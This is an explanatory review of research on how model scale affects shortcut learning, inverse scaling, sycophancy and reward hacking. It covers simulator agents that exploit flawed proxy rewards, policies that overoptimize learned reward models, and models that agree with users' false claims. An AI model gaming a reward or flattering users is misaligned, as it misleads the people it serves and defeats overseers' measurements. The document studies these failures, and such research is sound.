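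The standard network used the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Teney and colleagues replaced it with a curve made of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a new network with the current curve, and an outer loop then adjusted the curve to raise accuracy on separate images in which only one half was informative. One resulting curve made the network rely more on the digits, and another made it rely more on the photographs.

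The new curves weakened the preference for simple features without removing it. The network with these curves was still less accurate on the photographs than a network trained on unambiguous images, and after enough training it again relied mainly on the digits. The method also needs images in which the shortcut fails, so someone has to decide which feature is intended.

Teney and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network's width affected which functions it could represent but not which ones it was biased toward. The learned curves also kept working when they changed the networks' width, but they tested this on tables of numbers, not collages.

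The training objective can have a larger effect. A standard classifier learns how probable each label is given the image. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained generative classifiers, which learn how probable the image is given each label and choose the label that makes it most probable. On the Waterbirds dataset, such a model has to learn about the bird as well as the background, because both are part of the image. Without pretraining, its worst-group accuracy was 79.4 percent, compared with 32.2 percent for a standard classifier.

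The generative model had 395 million parameters and the smallest standard network only 26 million, so Li and colleagues checked whether size could explain the difference. Enlarging the standard network from 50 to 152 layers did not improve its accuracy, though the 152-layer network was still much smaller than the generative model. A comparison on CivilComments is more convincing because the two models had the same architecture and number of parameters. The generative classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 61.4 percent, compared with 35.7 percent for the standard one, but it was less accurate on ordinary test data, at 79.8 percent compared with 91.4 percent.

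*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) similarly reports that three vision transformers with the same architecture but different pretraining methods relied to different degrees on parts of the image outside the labeled object. The model trained with DINO, in which one network learns to match another's outputs, appears to have relied on them least.

### Image–text models in 2025 and 2026

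Recent work on model size has moved to models such as CLIP, which are trained on captioned pictures from the web to match images with descriptions. To classify a picture, the model picks the description that fits best. It needs no training on the benchmark, so any shortcut it uses comes from its original training data.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, from July 2026, makes the broadest comparison, covering 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can suggest the wrong type of car. With a different set of text descriptions, the UrbanCars correlation rose to 0.19, which is still weak.

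These models also differ in design and training data, so the researchers selected 11 sets of models in which only size varied. On average, the larger model in a pair gained 2.6 points on ImageNet, lost 0.6 on CelebA and lost 4.2 on UrbanCars. The researchers conclude that scaling reduces worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, but this evidence for a general decline is thin. The larger model did better in 12 of the 26 pairs and worse in 13. Nine pairs come from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, that share one Google dataset, and in the published figures those pairs lost an average of 14.9 points. The other 17 pairs gained an average of 1.5 points. Accuracy can also rise and fall within a single series. For four CLIP models in order of size, it was 72.8, 48.8, 70.0 and 78.4 percent.

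On UrbanCars, model size correlated more strongly with accuracy when the background and the accompanying object both matched the type of car (0.52) than when both suggested the wrong type (0.16). Larger models may be better at both recognizing cars and using context, and these two improvements would work against each other on the conflicting images.

*From What to How* (2025) found a more consistent benefit. Larger CLIP models were better at separating real pictures of a class from distractors that share only a spurious feature with it. That test ranks pictures by how well they match one class, while UrbanCars makes the model choose between two classes when the context may favor the wrong one. A model could therefore improve on the first test without improving on the second. For ordinary image classifiers, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026)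 reports that larger models were slightly more accurate overall on seven datasets but did not consistently improve for the worst-off group.

Worst-group accuracy was more consistently related to training data than to model size. In the comparison of 194 models, its correlation with the number of training examples was 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. Models trained on a curated set of about 2 billion image–text pairs averaged 78.7 percent on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* attributes this gap to curation alone. But the curated set comes from the developers of one model family, MobileCLIP2, so differences in model design may explain some of the gap.

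The same study offers some evidence on input dimensionality. Across 25 matched comparisons, higher image resolution raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 3.4 points on average and left CelebA almost unchanged. Going from 256 to 384 pixels on each side added 9.8 points on UrbanCars, while going from 224 to 384 added nothing. Dividing the images into patches 32 pixels wide instead of 16 lowered UrbanCars accuracy by 6.8 points on average. In the linear theory, extra inputs favored shortcuts because they carried only noise that a model could use to memorize training examples, whereas extra pixels in a photograph can also show more detail of the car.

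## Tests of language models of different sizes without further training

Researchers can also compare model sizes without further training. They give the same prompts to several models from one family, such as Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and compare the answers. The shortcut is either in the prompt or in patterns the models already learned from ordinary text, so any difference in the answers comes from the models and not from new training on the task.

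The difference may still not come from the number of parameters, because in some model families the larger models were also trained on more data. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the amount of training data for several families. OpenAI trained each of its GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, but DeepMind trained its 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 199 billion tokens and its 70-billion-parameter one on 1,340 billion tokens.

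### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse as models get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports on a public contest to find such tasks. The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Entrants tested their tasks on GPT-3 models. The organizers then ran them on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task couldn't win just because of quirks in one model family. Paid workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time on every winning task. Eleven tasks won third prizes. The organizers gave no first or second prize, because no entrant made a strong enough case that the failure would matter in practice.

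McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes.

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | What larger models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the prompt | Memo Trap, Redefine, Resisting Correction, Prompt Injection | End a proverb in the usual way when told to end it differently |
| Imitation of human errors | Modus Tollens | Reject a valid inference that people also often get wrong |
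| An easier task resembles the real one | NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression | Choose "dog" when asked what a beagle is not |
| Correct but misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | Judge a bet by how it turned out |

These causes are hypotheses based on similarities between the tasks. The contest can't measure how common inverse scaling is, because entrants were looking for tasks that show it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports inverse scaling in 12 of 204 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large general collection of tests.

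### Hindsight Neglect

Hindsight Neglect is the task closest to shortcut learning. The prompt describes ten bets and labels each one a right or wrong decision. In one, Michael has a 91 percent chance of losing $900 and a 9 percent chance of winning $5. He loses, and the label is "N" for no. In another, David has a 70 percent chance of winning $250 and a 30 percent chance of losing $5. He wins, and the label is "Y."

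The labels follow expected value, which is about −$819 for Michael's bet and $173.50 for David's. But in all ten examples the good bets also won and the bad ones lost, so judging by the outcome would give the same labels. In the final question, David has a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5, and he wins. The expected value is −$46.70, so the correct answer is no, but judging by the outcome would give yes.

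Small models answered about half of these questions correctly, the rate expected from guessing. Models trained with more than roughly 10²² arithmetic operations scored below that rate.

It would be easy to conclude that larger models prefer shortcuts. Suppose, though, that a model judges by the outcome on a share s of the questions, by expected value on a share c, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy when the two rules disagree is

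c + (1 − s − c)/2 = 1/2 + (c − s)/2.

An accuracy of 50 percent means only that c equals s. Both may be zero, in which case the model uses neither rule and has no preference between them. An accuracy of 20 percent means that s exceeds c by 60 percentage points, so the model has at least picked up the outcome pattern. McKenzie and colleagues also interpret the results as showing that the small models could neither do the task nor pick up the pattern. Anthropic's models of every size also got worse at the task during training, which is consistent with models learning to pick up the pattern as they train.

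To measure preference, researchers would also need questions on which the two rules agree. Accuracy on those questions would be 1/2 + (c + s)/2, and researchers could then calculate c and s from the two results.

### Larger models that recovered

Wei, Kim and colleagues gave the eleven tasks to PaLM, whose largest model took about five times as much computation to train as any in the contest. Accuracy on six tasks fell and then rose again, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. Results improved throughout on one task and stayed inverse on the other four. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were:

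| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

Their tentative explanation is that a medium-sized model can do only the easier, misleading task, while a large model can ignore that task and do the intended one. The results on Hindsight Neglect fit this explanation well. The largest model could apparently calculate expected values, and it mostly used them even though the examples equally supported judging bets by their outcomes.

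Some of the other results are only loosely U-shaped, because the largest model still did worse than the smallest on four of the six tasks. The smallest model is also a poor baseline, because Google trained it on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion. Every correct answer in the Modus Tollens task is "Yes," so a model can get a perfect score by always answering yes.

The prompt affected accuracy as much as model size did. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one example with its reasoning written out, the largest model's accuracy on NeQA rose from 40 to 89 percent. With the same kind of prompt, models of every size scored above 99 percent on Modus Tollens.

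OpenAI's models showed a similar recovery. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then reached 100 percent with GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 belongs to the same series, so better training may explain the jump as well as size does. GPT-4 still scored below chance on Memo Trap. On Prompt Injection, by contrast, models first improved and then got worse. The task is to copy text without obeying commands inside it, and a model has to be fairly capable before it will obey such a command by mistake.

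By 2025 many of these tasks were easy for leading models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of them. All three scored above 98 percent on Modus Tollens, and most results on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were nearly perfect.

Inverse scaling still occurs elsewhere. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared models that take images and text, and found 13 kinds of question, including jigsaw puzzles and detecting forged images, on which larger models did worse in at least three of four model families. But a decline with size doesn't have to involve a shortcut. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* found inverse scaling on 7.7 percent of ordinary benchmark problems and traced it to overlong reasoning brought on by the prompt, not to spurious patterns.

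### Shortcut words and formats in prompts

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in prompts. Each prompt contained four labeled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut," to the examples with one label. They added the same trigger to test texts with the other label and measured how far accuracy fell.

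They concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Part of their evidence is that a common word used as a trigger lowered accuracy by an average of 33.7 points in the larger of two GPT-2 models and by 1.0 point in the smaller. But the smaller model scored about 50 percent even without a trigger, so it wasn't really doing the task. It could also follow a stronger trigger, since an added sentence lowered its accuracy on product reviews from 52 to 10 percent.

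The OPT models, from Meta, allow a better comparison because all of them could do the task. Averaging the published drops over the datasets gives these figures, in percentage points:

| OPT model | Classification, common word | Classification, sentence | Information extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 8.8 | 29.6 | 9.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 9.4 | 29.5 | 4.4 |
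| 13 billion | 18.9 | 32.9 | 5.5 |

Only the first column shows much of an increase, and most of that comes from the largest model. The sentence did about the same harm at every size. In the extraction task, where models had to find a name or date that the examples marked with a trigger, the larger models mostly lost less. Tang and colleagues report inverse scaling for extraction too, but their results for OPT show the opposite.

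Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested models on shortcuts that occur in ordinary text. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task in which fine-tuned classifiers often rely on shared words. For example, "The actor encouraged the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer," though the two sentences have nearly the same words. With three examples in the prompt, the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters were right on 75.3, 48.5 and 3.6 percent of such pairs, respectively.

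This decline is large, and the smallest model's lead was real. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.5 percent and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 100 percent, so the larger model answered "follows" almost every time. ChatGLM3, with only 6 billion parameters, did exactly the same, while GPT-4 got 99.3 percent of the misleading pairs right.

The decline also depended on the prompt. Without examples, the three Llama models scored 40.0, 42.2 and 40.7 percent on the misleading pairs. When the prompt included examples with step-by-step reasoning, they scored 34.9, 51.1 and 66.2 percent, so the largest model was now the best. Because the same parameters can produce either trend, it's hard to infer a fixed preference for shortcuts from these scores.

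### Agreement with the user

A language model can also use the user's opinion as a shortcut to an answer, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2022 Perez and colleagues gave models a description of a user whose views were clear, then asked them questions about politics, philosophy and language research. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, repeated the user's view more often, and training on human feedback did not reduce this tendency.

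Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on PaLM in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8 percent from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0 percent from 62 to 540 billion. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions raised agreement by 26.0 percent, more than either increase in size did. They suggest in a footnote that larger models may simply be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. The Hindsight Neglect results have the same ambiguity.

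In a second experiment, the researchers showed the instruction-trained models 2,500 plainly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them. When the prompt said that the user agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree as well, even though the larger ones could evidently tell that it was false. Further training on examples in which a claim's truth was independent of the user's opinion largely stopped the larger models from doing this, but the smallest began to agree with every false sum.

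Wei, Huang and colleagues saw little sycophancy in ChatGPT and Bard in 2023, but later studies have found plenty in other settings. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with false beliefs 63.7 percent of the time on average when the user stated an opinion, with a range of 46.6 to 95.1 percent across models. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, privately judged a post with how they replied to its author, and found the replies more agreeable or noncommittal. Neither study isolates the effect of model size. Some research now looks at training, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the questions from Perez and colleagues to compare successive training stages.

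### Longer reasoning and spurious features

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, so they can use more computation without more parameters. Gema and colleagues asked whether longer reasoning makes models rely more or less on spurious features. In one task, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives. Study hours correlated with the real grades at 0.73, and sleep and stress were much less informative. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of 8 or 16 students with their actual grades mostly corrected this.

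Only some models showed the effect. When the researchers set the length of reasoning, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse, Qwen3-32B improved, and several others showed no clear trend. When models chose their own length, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse.

In another task, models had to count two pieces of fruit in a prompt that also contained irrelevant statements about probability. Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent with longer reasoning. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70 percent for its shortest answers and 30 percent for its longest. The DeepSeek R1 comparison sorted five answers to each question by length, so it doesn't prove that length lowered accuracy, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

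*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the same sorting method in a follow-up. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With misleading material in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on all four, for every model tested. But Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference on the contest's tasks, so the weaknesses that appear with more parameters probably differ from those that appear with more reasoning.

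### From answering a prompt to optimizing a reward

None of these tests rewards the model for using the shortcut. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the researchers choose questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In reward hacking, the shortcut raises the score, and training then makes it more common. McKenzie and colleagues connect shortcut use in these tests to reward hacking because predicting text is a proxy for being useful, but the models they tested had never been trained to raise a score on these tasks.

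A difference between sizes in a prompting test may disappear in training. If training maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose an exploit earns 1 point more than an honest answer and β is 0.1. If a small model uses the exploit 1 percent of the time before training and a large one 10 percent, the best policy uses it 99.6 percent of the time for the small model and 99.96 percent for the large one.

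The starting rate matters much more when it is tiny, because training can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives. If a small model would produce the exploit once in 100,000 answers and training samples only 10,000, the exploit has about a 10 percent chance of ever appearing.

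## Experiments with agents of different sizes in simulated environments

Simulators are useful for studying what happens when a shortcut earns reward, because researchers define both the proxy and true rewards and can calculate each exactly. In 2022, Pan and colleagues used four simulators for the first systematic test of whether larger policies hack rewards more. They varied the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude.

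### Four simulators and nine flawed rewards

In the traffic simulator, the policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic simulator, the policy sees test results and decides whether to tighten, loosen or keep social-distancing rules. The third policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth policy plays the Atari game River Raid, flying a plane over a river.

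Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies with three types of flaw. Some include the right considerations but give them the wrong weights. Others use the wrong concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. One has the wrong scope, because it measures speed on only part of the road.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Weights | Did not fall |
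| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Weights | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Fell abruptly |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | Weights | Did not fall |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Fell abruptly |
| River Raid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | Did not fall |
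| River Raid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | Did not fall |
| Blood glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Fell gradually |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. Wrong concepts did harm in three of four cases, and wrong weights in one of four. But these numbers are small, and three of the four abrupt falls come from the traffic simulator, so they are not independent evidence.

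### The car that stops merging

In the best-known case, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. The true reward favors short commutes, and the proxy favors a high average speed. Small networks let the autonomous car merge, but large ones stop it on the ramp so the cars already on the highway don't have to slow down.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 18 meters per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 20 meters per second, and the average speed is 400/21, or about 19. The proxy therefore favors stopping. Over a distance of 1,000 meters, each commute takes about 56 seconds if the car merges. If it stays on the ramp for 300 seconds, the average commute is

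(20 × 50 + 300) / 21 ≈ 62 seconds,

and it keeps rising for as long as the car is stuck.

When a car stops, the average speed drops immediately, while the benefit comes later and is spread over many other cars. This may be why small networks didn't find the exploit, although the experiment didn't test this.

In the epidemic simulator, the proxy covered health and the economy but not the political cost of restrictions. The larger policy imposed rules much earlier than the smaller one, before intensive care units had filled up. It kept hospital use and the overall level of restrictions low, but the political cost was high because the rules were strict when the public could see little sign of infection. Judged by the proxy alone, this is an improvement. The harm comes entirely from the omitted political cost, much as an omitted attribute causes the harm in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender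 example.

River Raid shows that greater capability can raise both the proxy and the true reward, even when the proxy is clearly wrong. One proxy rewarded the plane for staying in the air and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the game's ordinary score, which includes points for destroying enemies. Larger networks generally flew better. They shot less, but they survived longer and earned points toward the true reward by passing checkpoints.

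### Longer training, finer actions and better observations

Pan and colleagues also varied three other aspects of an agent's capability, each in one simulator.

An experiment in River Raid varied training time, using a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. At first the proxy and true reward rose together, but with more training the true reward fell. Making the networks larger had done no harm under a proxy with the same type of flaw. Longer training and a larger network are therefore not interchangeable, even though both count as "optimization power."

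*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric explanation for this kind of reversal. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training first moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward. When the policy reaches a side of the region, it can only continue along that side, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

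A simplified example with two coordinates shows how further training can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Let the proxy reward be x + y and the true reward x − y/2, and suppose x cannot exceed 1. Training starts at (0, 0) and moves to (1, 1), which raises the proxy from 0 to 2 and the true reward from 0 to 0.5. From there only y can increase. Moving to (1, 2) raises the proxy to 3 but lowers the true reward to 0. This decline comes from training the same network for longer. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore arise because larger networks get further along the same path in the same number of steps.

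To test finer actions, Pan and colleagues rounded each car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps allowed more precise driving, but the true reward fell as the steps became smaller, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. To test better observations, they randomly tested a larger share of the simulated population for infection, which gave the policy more accurate information about the epidemic. The proxy reward again hardly changed, and the true reward fell slightly.

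These two results are weaker evidence of reward hacking than the merging case, because the more capable agents didn't get a clearly higher proxy reward. They may have found policies with similar proxy rewards that happened to earn less true reward.

### Why none of this varies input dimensionality

The test of finer actions comes closest to testing dimensionality, but it concerns outputs rather than inputs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a version of the traffic simulator in which the policy outputs ten numbers between 0 and 1. Rounding each number to a multiple of 0.5 allows 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, combinations, while rounding to a multiple of 0.1 allows 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion. The finer rounding gives the policy many more combinations to choose from, but the output still has ten dimensions.

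Testing more people for infection likewise makes the policy's inputs more accurate without increasing their number. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' version of the epidemic simulation, the policy receives 312 numbers at any testing rate.

Comparisons between the simulators are weak evidence about input dimensionality too, because the simulators also differ in their tasks, proxies and training methods. River Raid was the only simulator in which larger networks never lowered the true reward. Its input is thousands of pixels, while traffic has 50 inputs in that version and blood glucose has 96.

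*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on a set of levels and measured how much reward they lost on new ones. The reward function was correct throughout, so the experiment tested shortcut learning rather than reward hacking.

In the motivating example, the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, agents earned reward for moving forward through a level. The timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen are correlated with progress, and agents that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target reward on the training levels. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

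To control the number of inputs, Song and colleagues built a task in which an agent had to steer a simple linear system. By default, each observation had 100 core inputs, whose relation to the system's state was the same in every level, and 1,000 level-specific inputs, whose relation to the state changed from level to level. Within a single level, an agent could use either set. The loss on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs, so ten times as many of these inputs would make the loss about 3.2 times as large.

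Adding layers or widening them reduced this loss. Every layer was linear, so the larger networks could represent only what a single layer could, and the improvement must have come from which solution training reached. Wider and deeper networks also did better in CoinRun, a platform game, and in some of the simulated physics tasks, depending on the activation function. But greater size did not always help. When Song and colleagues trained standard image networks on 100 CoinRun levels, versions of one design with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored about 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on new levels, after scoring 10 on the training levels.

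The opposite effects of size in the two studies are compatible. Song's agents had a correct reward, and a policy that used only the core inputs could do well on both training levels and new ones. In the merging case, the policy with the highest proxy reward was the harmful one, so better optimization led toward it.

### Are the abrupt falls phase transitions?

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt falls phase transitions, meaning capability thresholds at which an agent's behavior changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. This matters for safety because tests on smaller networks would not reveal the coming drop. They proposed detecting policies that have changed in this way by comparing their behavior with that of a trusted policy.

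In the merging case, the behavior does change in kind, since merging and stopping are different actions. It is harder to establish whether the change happens at a sharp threshold in size. For example, if researchers test eight sizes spaced evenly on a log scale over three orders of magnitude, each network has about 2.7 times as many parameters as the one before. A fall between two neighboring sizes could then be sudden or gradual over that interval.

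The number of training runs at each size also matters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models on addition with hundreds of random seeds per size, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the runs formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose more gradually. No run succeeded below a certain minimum size, but that minimum was much smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded.

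The same could happen with reward hacking. Suppose the chance that a run finds an exploit is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five increasing sizes. With one run per size, there is a 57 percent chance that the runs find no exploit up to some size and find one at every larger size. A plot of those runs would look like a phase transition, even though the chance of finding an exploit rises steadily.

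The random seed alone can determine which feature an agent follows. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in simple mazes. In one experiment, 100 agents that differed only in their random seed learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line, and others the gem. Most of this variation seems to come from which color channel an agent had learned to use, since yellow appears in both the red and green channels. Rarer behavior took even more runs to find. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

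The traffic simulator may have the same problem. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies there with five seeds per method, including methods that penalize a policy for departing from ordinary driving. With one such penalty, the median true reward was −1,340, better than the ordinary driving policy's −2,280, but the standard deviation across seeds was 22,600. If four runs scored close to the median, the fifth must have scored roughly −52,000 to −58,000, about as badly as policies trained with no penalty. One run in five would then have hacked the reward completely, at the same network size and settings.

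### Proxies written by hand

Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to study misspecification, and a different set could have given a higher or lower count than five in nine. The count is therefore not an estimate of how often larger networks hack rewards in general.

The result can also depend on which reward counts as the true one. In their blood glucose case, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator but treat health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. A policy that spends more to keep a patient healthier could therefore count as reward hacking in the first study and as an improvement in the second.

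Later work confirms that the proxies are hackable but does not replicate the effect of size. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties rather than network sizes. In their experiments, training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the median true reward from −2,280 to −57,380 in traffic, from −12.3 to −29.6 in the epidemic simulator, and from −72,600 to −599,000 in blood glucose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same simulators, with three seeds, to test a method for correcting a proxy with simulated human preferences. Training for longer on the corrected rewards did no harm in the traffic and epidemic simulators but eventually lowered the true reward in blood glucose. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses the traffic and epidemic simulators to test a remedy.

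*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025), a broader study, examined the reward instead of the network. It analyzed 15,247 training episodes across 15 environments and five learning algorithms. How often agents hacked the reward depended significantly on how often they received it and how closely it matched the true objective.

The networks in this kind of research are also much smaller than current language models, which have billions of parameters. Song and colleagues noted in 2019 that most reinforcement learning policies had fewer than a million. A simulator policy also usually starts from random weights and learns about its task only through the reward. Extra parameters could help a language model find exploits, but they could also help it use what it has already learned about human goals, and the traffic experiments can't measure that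 second effect.

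## Experiments on optimizing against learned reward models

In the simulators, researchers wrote the proxy rewards by hand, so they could vary only the size of the policy. When the proxy is a learned reward model, they can vary the size of the reward model too. In the best-known experiment, a larger reward model let the policy reach a higher true reward. Larger policies overoptimized by almost the same amount as smaller ones.

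### A reward model in place of people

Tracking the true reward through many training runs would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true reward. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the gold model labeled the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and used their scores as the proxy reward.

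The researchers then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters, or best-of-n sampling, which leaves them unchanged and selects the answer with the highest proxy reward from n samples. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the selected answer was "A sponge" from 10 samples and a description of a tornado from 100. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the true reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts vary widely, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

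### KL divergence and the two curves

To plot these curves, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimization had moved the policy. They used KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀ give to the same answer y:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers that π writes.

An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of 0. If every answer the new policy gives is ten times as likely as it was before, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, it depends only on n:

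KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That comes to 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, as the distance. Setting the true reward of the starting policy to 0, they found that these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The other formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

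The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

and its height is β times that distance. With α = 1 and invented values of β, the peaks are:

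| Method | β | Distance d at the peak | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 2.50 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

In both methods, lowering β by a fifth raises the peak in true reward and moves it to a larger distance d. For best-of-n, the ideal number of samples rises from about 150 to about 1,400. With β = 0.25, the true reward would fall back to its starting level at d = 4, but reaching that distance would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

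Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning can't be compared at equal KL divergence, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence to reach the same proxy reward. Penalizing KL divergence during training didn't help and had an effect similar to stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The signal-plus-noise formula can't produce the decline after the peak. Gao and colleagues attribute most of that decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

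### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters while varying the size of the reward model. With reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every size, and β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Larger reward models therefore allowed more optimization before the true reward peaked, and the peak was higher.

This is good evidence that size helps, but the proxies and the gold model all had the GPT-3 architecture. A larger proxy may have matched the gold model partly by resembling it, and that resemblance wouldn't carry over to human judges.

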